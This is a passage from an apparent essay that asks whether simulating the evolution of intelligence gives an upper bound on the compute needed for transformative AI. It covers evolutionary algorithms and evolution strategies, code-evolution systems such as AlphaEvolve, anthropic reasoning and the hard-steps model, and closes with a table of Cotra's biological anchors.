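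POET eventually ran out of new challenges as well. Its designers had given it only a few kinds of obstacle, which it could make larger but not add to, so more computation would not have helped. A follow-up version in 2020 could generate more varied terrain, and it was still inventing and solving new courses when the run ended. That version is also limited, because its walkers can only ever cross bumpy ground.

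A more general limit, according to Hannun, is that in most evolutionary algorithms the programmer fixes how a genome turns into a body or a network, how candidates reproduce and how the program scores them. In nature all of these evolved. Hannun suggests letting them evolve in simulations too, but starting with organisms that can already reproduce, so that reproduction doesn't have to evolve from scratch. This might keep evolution going for longer, but somebody would have to notice when an undirected simulation had produced something interesting. Hannun wrote in 2021 that evolutionary algorithms had so far brought only "limited improvements" to the best machine learning. He still wanted more investment in them, partly because evolution did most of the computation behind human intelligence.

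These stalls show that a simulation could easily use 10^41 FLOP without evolving intelligence. Running Tierra or the original POET for a billion times longer would probably produce similar results. The stalls are not evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve, because the simulated worlds were too simple to require it.

### Random changes against gradients

Even a search that keeps improving may need far more computation than the usual way of training neural networks. The best-known comparison is *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI, 2017). An evolution strategy makes many copies of a network, changes every parameter in each copy by a small random amount, and scores the copies on the task. It then moves the original network's parameters towards those of the copies that scored well. Reinforcement learning also works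 by trial and error, but it usually varies the network's actions rather than its parameters, and uses gradient descent to make successful actions more likely.

OpenAI's evolution strategy taught a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes using 1,440 processor cores. An hour of evolution on 720 cores beat a day of a standard reinforcement learning method on 23 of 51 Atari games and lost on the other 28. The evolution strategy needed roughly three to ten times as much play, but each game took less computation because it didn't have to calculate a gradient. It also ran well on many machines in parallel because they only had to exchange scores.

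That was a surprisingly good result for random changes, which should become less informative as networks grow. Suppose a program has two parameters, A and B. Raising A by one unit adds 3 points to its score, and raising B by one unit subtracts 1. A trial that raises both adds 2 points, and a second trial that raises A and lowers B adds 4. It takes both results to work out the two effects. With *d* parameters, it takes at least *d* trials, because each trial gives only one number. A gradient gives all *d* effects at once, and for a neural network it takes only a few times as much computation as a single trial.

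Evolution strategies choose their changes at random, so they need even more trials to get an accurate answer. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate the error for the case where the effects of small changes simply add up. When the random changes to each parameter are independent, the result is:

*average squared error ÷ squared length of the true gradient = (d + 1) / N*

*N* is the number of random directions, and the program tests each one forwards and backwards. To reduce this ratio to a tenth, a program needs 30 directions for two parameters, about 10,000 for a thousand and 10 billion for a billion.

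Evolution strategies can make progress on large networks even when, as the formula predicts, their gradient estimates are inaccurate. Many parameters may have almost no effect on the task, and errors in those do no harm. If only *k* independent directions affect the score, the error that matters falls to (*k* + 1)/*N*, however many parameters the network has. Random changes can also work when there is no gradient to compute, for instance because the parameters are whole numbers or the score jumps suddenly. When a reward arrives only at the end of a long task, reinforcement learning also has to estimate its gradient from noisy trials, so its advantage over evolution strategies shrinks.

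#### Evolving language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy to fine-tune large language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the already trained models further training on Countdown, a task that involves combining a few numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The evolution strategy tested only 30 random variants at each step, yet it beat two standard reinforcement learning methods on all seven models. It raised the accuracy of one model with 3 billion parameters from 10% to 60.5%, while the best result from reinforcement learning was 32.5%. In most cases, the evolution strategy matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many evaluations.

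For 3 billion parameters and 30 directions, the formula gives an error ratio of 100 million. Qiu and colleagues suggest that small populations may work because fine-tuning depends on relatively few directions. If it depended on only ten, the ratio for those directions would be 11/30, which is low enough to make progress. This explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it. Countdown is also a single, narrow puzzle.

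Training a language model from scratch is a closer test of what evolution had to do. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, using a method called EGGROLL. A neural network's parameters are mostly arranged in large tables, and an ordinary evolution strategy needs a separate random number for every entry. EGGROLL can multiply two short lists of random numbers to produce the changes to a whole table. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that takes 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. For billion-parameter models and large populations, training ran about a hundred times faster than with an ordinary evolution strategy.

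Kaya and Hashemi found that for a table of this size, the shortcut increases the average squared error by only 0.098%. EGGROLL therefore solves a hardware problem with almost no loss of accuracy, but the information problem remains because the error still grows with the number of parameters.

Sarkar and colleagues trained a small network to predict text one character at a time, using populations from two to 1,048,576. The largest population reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte (lower is better). A network of a different design, with the same number and width of layers, reached 3.58 when trained by basic gradient descent on the same amount of data per step. But the largest population took about 180 times as many hours on graphics chips. The researchers present the method as a way to use extra computation when data is scarce. For the milestone, the result shows that even a slightly better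 result from random changes can take over 100 times as much computing.

Thirty variants were enough to improve a trained language model, while a tiny untrained one benefited from a million. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the difference is still informative, because gradient descent on human text had already given the trained model most of its abilities.

Evolution strategies are still improving quickly as a way to finish training a model. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL on a model with 14 billion parameters and raised its accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition from 7% to 33%. Kaya and Hashemi then found a way to test each random direction once instead of twice. In fourteen comparisons with the original method at equal training time, their version did significantly better in eleven and significantly worse in none.

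### When a language model proposes the mutations

A random mutation in a computer program usually breaks it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, avoids most of these failures by using a language model to suggest the changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the language model rewrites some of the better programs in a population, and that the user typically writes the fitness function.

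For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists other uses, including scheduling work in data centres and designing hardware circuits. Open versions now exist, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

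The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), applies a similar process to a coding agent, which is a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent edits its own code, and the system keeps an archive of earlier versions so that it can return to one and try different changes. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model stayed the same throughout, so only the tools and procedures around it evolved.

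Evolutionary searches that use language models to propose changes have produced real achievements, but they do not show how much computation it would take to evolve intelligence from scratch. The language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and code, so the changes it proposes are often sensible. A fair estimate would have to include the computation used to train the model and the evolution of the people who wrote the text.

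People also do much of the work during an experiment. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies expert instructions, working example code and the fitness function before the search begins. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Natural evolution had no one to adjust the fitness function when species exploited loopholes in it.

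It is unclear how much evolution contributes to the results. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested two much simpler methods. One asks a language model for many separate programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of its earlier programs that ran successfully and asks for more. Both were competitive with code evolution systems, although neither favours high-scoring programs during the search as those systems do.

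In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of 100 rounds each, from four systems. The best final program was usually only four to six edits away from the starting program, and most other branches were dead ends. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the search added were exact copies of lines it had already deleted. Many later gains came from adjusting numbers rather than finding new ideas. When the researchers took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numbers with a standard method, 13 of 15 matched or beat the final result after 24 evaluations.

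Structural changes did happen, and Pelleriti and colleagues found that they were more likely than most edits to raise the score. But each edit in a path of six was suggested by a model that already knows how to program. This is much closer to an experienced engineer trying several ideas and keeping the best one than to the long accumulation of small steps that produced brains.

### Yampolskiy's challenge

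Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thought the field had achieved much less than it claimed. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), he argued that nobody had ever evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He counted a program as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. The evolutionary search could use existing libraries but could not start from an earlier version of the program.

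He reviewed the results that researchers had called competitive with human work and concluded that they were all optimisations of particular solutions. One project that claimed to create software automatically took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", followed by some stray characters. A program that printed "I love all humans" took about six million generations. He also cited an earlier review, which found that evolved programs never contained more than two nested loops.

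Yampolskiy gives two explanations for this failure. In most of the paper he blames a lack of computation, but in the conclusion he says that working programs are too isolated from one another for evolution to reach them by small improvements. Evolution should succeed on a large enough computer if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, more computation may not help until someone finds a better way to represent the programs.

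The experiments have been small. The longest run by John Koza, the pioneer of evolved programs, lasted 28.8 days on a machine with 1,000 nodes. Even at a generous 10^9 FLOP/s per node, that is about 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP. One experiment by Sarkar and colleagues used 128 graphics chips for a day, which would be 10^22 FLOP if each chip ran at 10^15 FLOP/s. By Cotra's estimate, the world's animals do that much computation in about a millisecond. The experiments' failure to evolve intelligence is therefore very weak evidence about what would happen with 10^41 FLOP.

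The second explanation probably applies better to ordinary computer code than to brains. Changing one random character in a program often stops it from running, while an animal with one changed gene can usually still live and learn. Yampolskiy argues that if software cannot evolve, the standard explanation for the origin of species must also be wrong. This follows only if code and genomes tolerate mutations equally well, and one of the critics he quotes says they do not. Small networks trained with EGGROLL improve steadily even though their parameters are whole numbers, so a search space can consist of separate points and still allow gradual improvement.

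He also rejects the idea that simulated worlds have been too simple, because the internet and virtual worlds such as Second Life are already very complex. Results from POET suggest that complexity alone isn't enough. Its walkers needed challenges just beyond their current ability, and a primitive program released onto the internet would find few of those.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues at Google, 2020) is the best candidate for a counterexample among experiments that do not use language models. The search started with empty programs and used random mutations to build them up from about 65 basic mathematical operations. Each program had to learn to tell two kinds of image apart. The search found a small neural network trained by gradient descent, then added several refinements that human researchers also use. The best program got about 84% of the images right, compared with about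 82% for a similar network designed by people.

Writing that program without a machine learning library could well take someone an hour, so it arguably passes the test of difficulty. It is less clear whether it evolved without human help, because the researchers chose the operations and the images, and divided every program into three parts, for setting up, predicting and learning. But every evolutionary experiment needs this kind of help, so disallowing it would rule them all out. The result is a modest success, though an odd one, because the best programs produced by random mutation had evolved to use gradient descent.

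AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine produce more impressive software but do not meet the challenge, since they start with working code and use a language model to change it. They fit quite well with another of Yampolskiy's predictions, that evolved software would result from AI rather than lead to it. He also thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine might one day supply the fitness function that such a search lacks. So far, language models have mostly supplied the mutations, while people still write the fitness function.

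## Could the evolution of human intelligence have been a rare accident?

Evolution may have needed a great deal of luck to produce human intelligence. If so, repeating all the neural computation in Earth's evolutionary history, about 10^41 FLOP by Cotra's estimate, would usually fail to produce it, and that figure would not be an upper bound on the compute needed.

The existence of humans doesn't rule out a rare accident, because nobody is around to observe the worlds without observers. This bias is called an observation selection effect. The physicist Brandon Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, explains this kind of bias with the example of a farmer whose barn is losing wheat. The farmer suspects either mice or rats, sets a trap and catches a mouse. The catch is very weak evidence against rats if the trap is too small to hold one. Similarly,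 the first planet that any species studies closely is its own, where life must already exist, so finding life there doesn't show whether life is common elsewhere.

The same bias affects estimates of how hard intelligence is to engineer. In the talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use. Both evolved on Earth, but this doesn't show that they are about equally difficult to engineer, as a naive engineer might suppose. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it. But every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however hard it is to evolve.

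Shulman and Bostrom compare two extreme possibilities. The first, Non-hard Intelligence, is the no-luck premise, under which most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the second, Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that evolution finds one on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. No conceivable computer could repeat evolution's success in the second case, yet the inhabitants of the lucky planet would see that intelligence had evolved on their planet, just as observers in the first case would.

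### Two ways to reason about being an observer

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from evidence like this. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two main approaches with an example called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room, and you discover that yours is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

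Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if tails, only one person in a hundred is. Your room number is therefore a hundred times more likely under heads, so the probability of heads is 100/101, or about 99%.

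Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence, other things being equal, for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before you see your room number, you should think tails is a hundred times more likely than heads. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and you should think heads and tails are equally likely.

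The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) give very different answers about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Under SSA, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them live on planets where intelligence evolved, whether that is easy or hard, so their existence is no evidence either way. SIA favors hypotheses on which there are more observers like us, and there would be far more if intelligence evolves easily. Someone who started out undecided should therefore conclude under SIA that Non-hard Intelligence is 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable, someone using SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

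SIA favours hypotheses under which more observers see what we see, and these aren't necessarily the ones that make intelligence easiest to evolve. We evolved about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and we have found no sign of aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly almost everywhere, few civilisations would start as late as ours, and aliens might have settled on Earth before humans could evolve. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SIA, intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. A one-in-a-thousand chance of success would multiply the milestone's expected compute by a thousand.

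Many people distrust such a strong conclusion from so little biology. SIA also implies that if there is any nonzero chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, then it certainly does. Shulman and Bostrom add that if computer simulations of brains can be conscious, SIA can turn a slight suspicion that we live in a simulation into near certainty. Some defenders of SIA accept these results, and for them the no-luck premise is fairly safe, at least against the possibility that intelligence was extremely unlikely to evolve. Everyone else has to look for evidence in the history of life.

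### Intelligent animals outside our own lineage

Under SSA, the useful evidence comes from things that evolution did not have to produce for humans to exist. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth makes the 100% hypothesis a hundred times more likely than the 1% hypothesis, because humans would exist in either case.

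Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same trait independently, provides similar evidence about intelligence. Selection guarantees that we will find each necessary ability among our own ancestors, but it doesn't guarantee that we will find it anywhere else. Shulman and Bostrom discuss three groups of animals:

- Octopuses have larger nervous systems for their body size than fish or reptiles. They use tools, remember what they have learned and communicate visually. The wormlike ancestor they share with humans had an extremely primitive nervous system.
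- Corvids, the family that includes crows and ravens, last shared an ancestor with humans about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without any training. Wild crows make tools, and they deceive other birds to protect their food stores.
- Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror. One review judged them comparable to the non-human great apes.

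Complex learning, memory and tool use evolved several times, starting from a worm. This is good evidence that no step between simple nervous systems and the abilities of a crow was extremely improbable. Those steps produced much of what an AI builder might want to evolve.

The intelligence of crows and octopuses is weaker evidence about human-level intelligence, because their brains may not scale. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat people at chess but cannot easily be adapted to anything else. An octopus brain could be very good at solving the problems octopuses face and still be a poor starting point for science or language. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that animal intelligence appears fairly general, so this possibility weakens the evidence but does not eliminate it.

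The separate lineages may also have shared some early luck. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, along with regulatory genes that were already present in a common ancestor. Similarly, an ancestor of octopuses, crows and humans could have acquired, by extraordinary luck, a trait that made intelligence easy for all three to evolve. Neurons may be such a trait. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once, so the evidence from convergent evolution doesn't show that they were easy to evolve.

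Comparing bird and mammal brains can help show how many times workable designs for intelligence evolved. If the two groups perform similar tasks with circuits that evolved separately, there were probably at least two such designs. If they inherited the important circuits from their common ancestor, the intelligence of crows is evidence that the design is flexible, but not that it could easily have evolved in the first place. Similar behaviour alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

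There is also no example of a distant lineage reaching human-level intelligence. This may not be evidence that human intelligence was a rare accident, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have already caused many extinctions and occupy the niche of the dominant tool-user. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) suggests that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, and notes that scientists still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. Even if intelligence did evolve several times among them, those relatives shared almost all of our evolutionary history, so this would be little evidence about how lucky the earlier stages were.

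Shulman thinks three explanations are still open. Human intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a worm, there may be a hard step between animals such as crows and humans, or the worm's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend. He does not think the evidence under SSA is strong enough to settle the matter for people who start with very different views.

### Why did it take so long?

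Carter thought a different kind of evidence, the timing of human evolution, showed that we were lucky. He noticed that life had taken about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, while the Sun would burn steadily for about 10 billion years in total. These times are surprisingly close, since biological evolution and the burning of a star are not directly related.

Carter compared the Sun's lifetime with the average time evolution would take to produce a civilisation if there were no time limit. That average could be much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, much longer, or about the same. If it were much shorter, a civilisation should have appeared while the Earth was still young. If it were about the same, two unrelated processes would take similar amounts of time, which Carter considered an unlikely coincidence.

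He therefore concluded that the average was much longer. Most habitable planets would then run out of time before intelligence evolved, and it would appear only on the few where evolution was unusually fast. Even there, evolution would rarely be much faster than necessary, so it would typically use up a large part of the time available. This is roughly what we find on Earth.

This argument counts directly against the no-luck premise. It relies on our not knowing the average time intelligence takes to evolve, which makes a close match with the Sun's lifetime look improbable in advance. It also relies on ruling out a long delay on a planet where intelligence was otherwise easy to evolve. Carter found it hard to imagine what could have caused such a delay.

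### The hard-steps model

Carter thought that if evolution was lucky, the luck must have come in a small number of improbable transitions, called hard steps. The expected waiting time for a hard step is longer than the whole period in which the planet is habitable. The origin of life might be one. Easier steps also have to happen, but the model leaves them out because they take so little time by comparison.

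Suppose that a hard step has a small, constant chance λ of happening each year. Its chance of happening within *t* years is then about λ*t*. If *n* such steps have to happen in order, the chance of completing all of them within *t* years is about:

*λ₁ × λ₂ × ... × λₙ × tⁿ / n!*

The same formula gives the chance of finishing within the planet's whole habitable period, *T*. To find out how early successful planets usually finish, we divide the first chance by the second. All the λs cancel, as does *n*!, which leaves:

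*share of successful planets that finish by time t = (t / T)ⁿ*

Shulman and Bostrom report a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson, who took Earth to have 1.1 billion habitable years left. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in total, 80% of that time (4.4 billion years) has passed. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish at least this early is 0.8^7, or about 21%, which matches Hanson's result. The table gives the share for other numbers of steps.

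| Hard steps | Successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.00000002% |

Seven hard steps are quite compatible with Earth's timing, twenty are doubtful and a hundred are almost impossible. Carter originally allowed only one or two, because he expected the Earth to stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily. By his figures, humans evolved when only 40% of the available time had passed, and there was just a 6% chance of completing three hard steps that early. Mills and colleagues cite later models in which life, or at least land plants, will die out in 1 to 1.9 billion years. A shorter remaining time is compatible with more hard steps, and Carter raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

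#### What the timing cannot reveal

The λs cancel, so we can use the timing to limit the number of hard steps but not to tell how hard any of them was. Hanson illustrates this with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about people who open all five in time. For those people, the two easy locks still take about as long as usual. The other three each take around a quarter of an hour, because anyone who spent longer probably ran out of time. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock with an average time of a million years would also take about a quarter of an hour in the cases we hear about.

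Under the model, it is very unlikely that human intelligence needed hundreds of improbable improvements in brain design, one after another. But the model is compatible with human intelligence having depended on a single step that happens on only one planet in 10^1000.

The model also suggests that few hard steps happened recently. If seven were scattered at random over 4.4 billion years, an average of about one would fall in the 600 million years since the first neurons. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that almost certainly no more than one happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If one of the seven did happen then, the chance that any of the other six also did is less than 1%.

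These results assume that a completed step is never undone, but an asteroid could wipe out the only species that had completed it. Shulman and Bostrom agree that this would lead the model to underestimate the number of hard steps. They expect the effect to be modest, because a longer history also gives the hard steps more chances to happen. The model also assumes that steps were delayed because they were improbable. If they were instead delayed until the environment changed, the dates would have to be interpreted differently.

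### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. They think historians of the Earth can easily explain a long delay, for which Carter could not think of a good reason. The young Earth had almost no oxygen in its air. Oxygen became a small but lasting part of the air about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and its level stabilised near today's only 420 to 400 million years ago.

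Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level. By this measure, the Earth has reliably had enough oxygen for people for only about the last 9% of its history. An open fire needs about 88% of today's level. Humans could therefore have evolved fairly quickly once the air allowed it and still have appeared late in the Earth's history.

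Mills and colleagues also question the usual way of identifying hard steps, which is to look for things that evolved only once. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each may look unique because other examples died out, because the first lineage outcompeted later ones, or because it changed the environment in a way that prevented a repeat. Early photosynthesis, for instance, added oxygen to the air and so destroyed the conditions in which life began.

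The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how easily a second example of an evolutionary event could disappear. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic structures from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. But *Paulinella* acquired similar structures from a different group of bacteria only 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had died out a billion years ago, scientists would probably not know that the event had happened twice.

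Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They acknowledge that the five candidates are spaced fairly evenly, with gaps averaging 0.84 billion years, as the model predicts. Their alternative also requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely. If most planets with photosynthesis never get an oxygen-rich atmosphere, or get one too late, then Earth was still lucky in its geology, though not in its biology.

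Their argument weakens Carter's evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve, but it doesn't show that intelligence is easy to evolve. Intelligence could require both a four-billion-year wait for oxygen and an improbable mutation afterwards. The dates suggest that few such improbable, or "hard", steps came after the oxygen. If the oxygen-rich period began 400 million years ago and will last another 1.1 billion, humans appeared 27% of the way through it. If intelligence required two hard steps within that period, it would appear this early on only 7% of the planets where it evolves. With three hard steps, the figure would be only 2%.

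An AI builder can also ignore oxygen, because simulated animals need it only if the programmer decides that they do. The time a planet takes to develop breathable air would therefore add no compute to the milestone. Only some kinds of luck would have to be repeated on a computer, so the question for AI is narrower than the question for biology.

### Which steps would an AI builder have to repeat?

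The first three of the five popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis and the complex cell. All three came before nervous systems, and a programmer can skip them, so their improbability adds no compute to the milestone. Multicellular animals matter mainly because they provide bodies for brains, and a programmer can build in simulated bodies from the start.

Neurons are a less certain case. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer models predict the behaviour of individual neurons quite well, which suggests that engineers understand the main principles. But the models could leave out some subtle property that matters for intelligence. If evolution produced that property only through extraordinary luck, programmers might have to search for it too, without knowing what they were looking for.

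In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil argues that if nothing stops civilisations from spreading once they exist, the lack of visible aliens means evolution must have been very lucky at some point on the way to humans. All of that luck could have occurred at the origin of life, which would leave the milestone unchanged. The evidence for luck is disputed, however. Mills and colleagues say that most people who search for alien signals are not puzzled by the silence, because they have searched so little of the available space.

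A hard step after the first neurons would raise the compute milestone. The evidence from octopuses and crows suggests that a hard step between worms and intelligent animals is unlikely, unless the common ancestor of octopuses and crows was already special. The remaining candidate is the transition from intelligent animals to humans. Erdil argues that this transition was too quick to be a hard step, since apes became humans within a few million years, while hard steps should usually be hundreds of millions of years apart. He estimates that gaps as short as the one between apes and humans would require around 100 hard steps, which fits badly with the time the Earth has left, as the table above shows.

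This argument is good but not conclusive. Suppose there were five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, and one of them could begin only after apes appeared about 10 million years ago. The chance of that step taking no more than 10 million years is about 1%. But if the step could have happened in any fairly intelligent animal, it might have been possible for hundreds of millions of years before it happened in an ape. In that case, the short time between apes and humans would not be surprising.

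### How much computation would bad luck add?

Erdil also tried to estimate how much more computation the simulation would need if human intelligence evolved by luck. He used Hanson's model of "grabby" civilisations, which spread through space and keep what they reach, to estimate that such a civilisation arises about once per 10^20 planets. That implies a chance of about 10^-20 per planet, assuming each planet has about 10 billion years.

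Erdil saw that running one simulated planet for longer would take far less computation than running many planets, because each new planet would have to repeat the steps an older one had already completed. In the hard-steps model, the chance of success grows as *tⁿ*, where *t* is time and *n* is the number of hard steps. With ten hard steps, running one planet for 100 times as long multiplies the chance by 100^10, or 10^20, and raises the milestone from 10^41 to only 10^43 FLOP. Running 10^20 planets would be hopeless, since it would raise the milestone to 10^61 FLOP.

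For *n* hard steps, the correction is about 20/*n* orders of magnitude, so one step would add twenty, two would add ten and six would add a little over three. Ahuja and Schmidt give Hanson's estimate as about six steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve, whereas Erdil used ten in his calculation. They report Erdil's overall view as an increase of up to six orders of magnitude, giving a range of 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. They also report his argument that no correction is needed if the important abilities evolved within the last 10 million years, because that is too recent to include a hard step.

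The true number could be higher than the upper figure of six orders of magnitude, because the formula works only if the steps are about equally hard. Suppose that nine of the ten steps each have a one-in-ten chance of happening in the time available, and the last has a chance of one in 10^11. The combined chance is still roughly 10^-20. Running for 100 times as long would almost certainly complete the first nine steps, but the last would have only a one-in-a-billion chance. A programmer would have to run the planet for about 10^11 times as long, rather than 100 times. As the example of the locks showed, we can't tell from the history of life whether the steps were about equally hard or one was far harder than the rest.

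In another way, the estimate is too pessimistic for AI. It counts every planet orbiting a star, including those unsuitable for life, and every barrier between a bare rock and a civilisation. Most of those barriers came before the first neurons. If only one hard step came afterwards, the correction depends on how unlikely that step was. A one-in-a-thousand chance of it happening in the time available would add about three orders of magnitude to the milestone, and a one-in-a-million chance would add about six.

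A late hard step might add much less computation, because a programmer could save the simulation and repeat only the last part. For example, suppose apes evolve human-level intelligence in only one out of a million tries, each lasting six million years. Rerunning the whole animal kingdom for that long takes about 10^39 FLOP by Cotra's estimate, so a million tries would take 10^45. But simulating only the brains of a population of 10,000 modern humans for that long would take about 2 × 10^33 FLOP. If the programmer could leave out all the other animals, and if simulating the surroundings took little computation, a million tries would need 2 × 10^39 FLOP, which is less than the original milestone.

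Saving the simulation would not help if evolution had reached a dead end much earlier. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which nervous systems evolve easily, but most early designs can never lead to human-level intelligence. Whichever design appears first takes over the available niches and prevents better ones from evolving. On most planets, evolution would then get stuck at fairly simple animals, however long it ran. The few planets where human-level intelligence evolved would have histories with ordinary timing, so the hard-steps model could not reveal the problem.

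If human intelligence depended on a lucky early design for the nervous system, octopuses, crows and humans would all have inherited it, so the convergent evolution of intelligence in these animals could not show how rare the design was. A programmer simulating evolution would have to start again with new nervous systems after each failure, or deliberately maintain several designs at once. If one design in a million could lead to human intelligence and the programmer could not recognise it early, the expected compute would rise from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP.

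## Is evolution the right comparison for training an AI system?

In her evolution anchor, Cotra estimates that training transformative AI would take about 10^41 FLOP, assuming that researchers' network designs and training methods are only about as efficient as natural selection. As she describes it, human ingenuity would then save very little compute compared with simulating evolution from a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. She doubted that it would save so little. Several other writers also think the figure is too high, but they disagree about why, and about whether a probable overestimate is still useful.

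### Cotra's six hypotheses

All six of Cotra's hypotheses concern the least compute that would be enough with the algorithms and network designs of 2020, after a few years of work to adapt them. Two of them, the evolution anchor and the lifetime anchor, start from a total amount of biological computation. The lifetime anchor starts from 10^24 FLOP, the total for a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds (32 years).

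Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by a thousand, mainly because AI systems learn from far more experience than people do. By her estimate, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, played for about 10,000 lifetimes. She then gave less weight to amounts of compute so small that some company would probably have succeeded with them already, which raised the median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

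For the other four hypotheses, Cotra started from the size of the AI system:

*training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of examples*

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. The horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change improved the model. It may be about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but years for a skill like learning a new profession. Cotra assumed that the model needs about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain.

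Three of these hypotheses are neural-network anchors, which differ only in their horizon length. They assume a model with about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Larger models need more training examples. For the longest horizons, the median is 10^38 FLOP, roughly the compute needed to learn from 3 × 10^14 examples that each last a subjective year.

The genome anchor also has a horizon of years, but only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes, which then grew into large brains, and researchers might do something similar. Cotra was sceptical because she calculated that, if this were possible, a model that quickly learned new video games should cost only about $2 million to train, and nobody had built one.

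| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing up, with the adjustments above | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Examples lasting from a second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of the genome, examples lasting years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Examples lasting from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
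| Long-horizon network | Examples lasting from 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of the six | More compute than any hypothesis predicts | Not estimated | 10% |

These weights come from Cotra's own text. Epoch AI's summary of her report swaps the weights for the short and long horizons.

### Why the evolution anchor gets 10%

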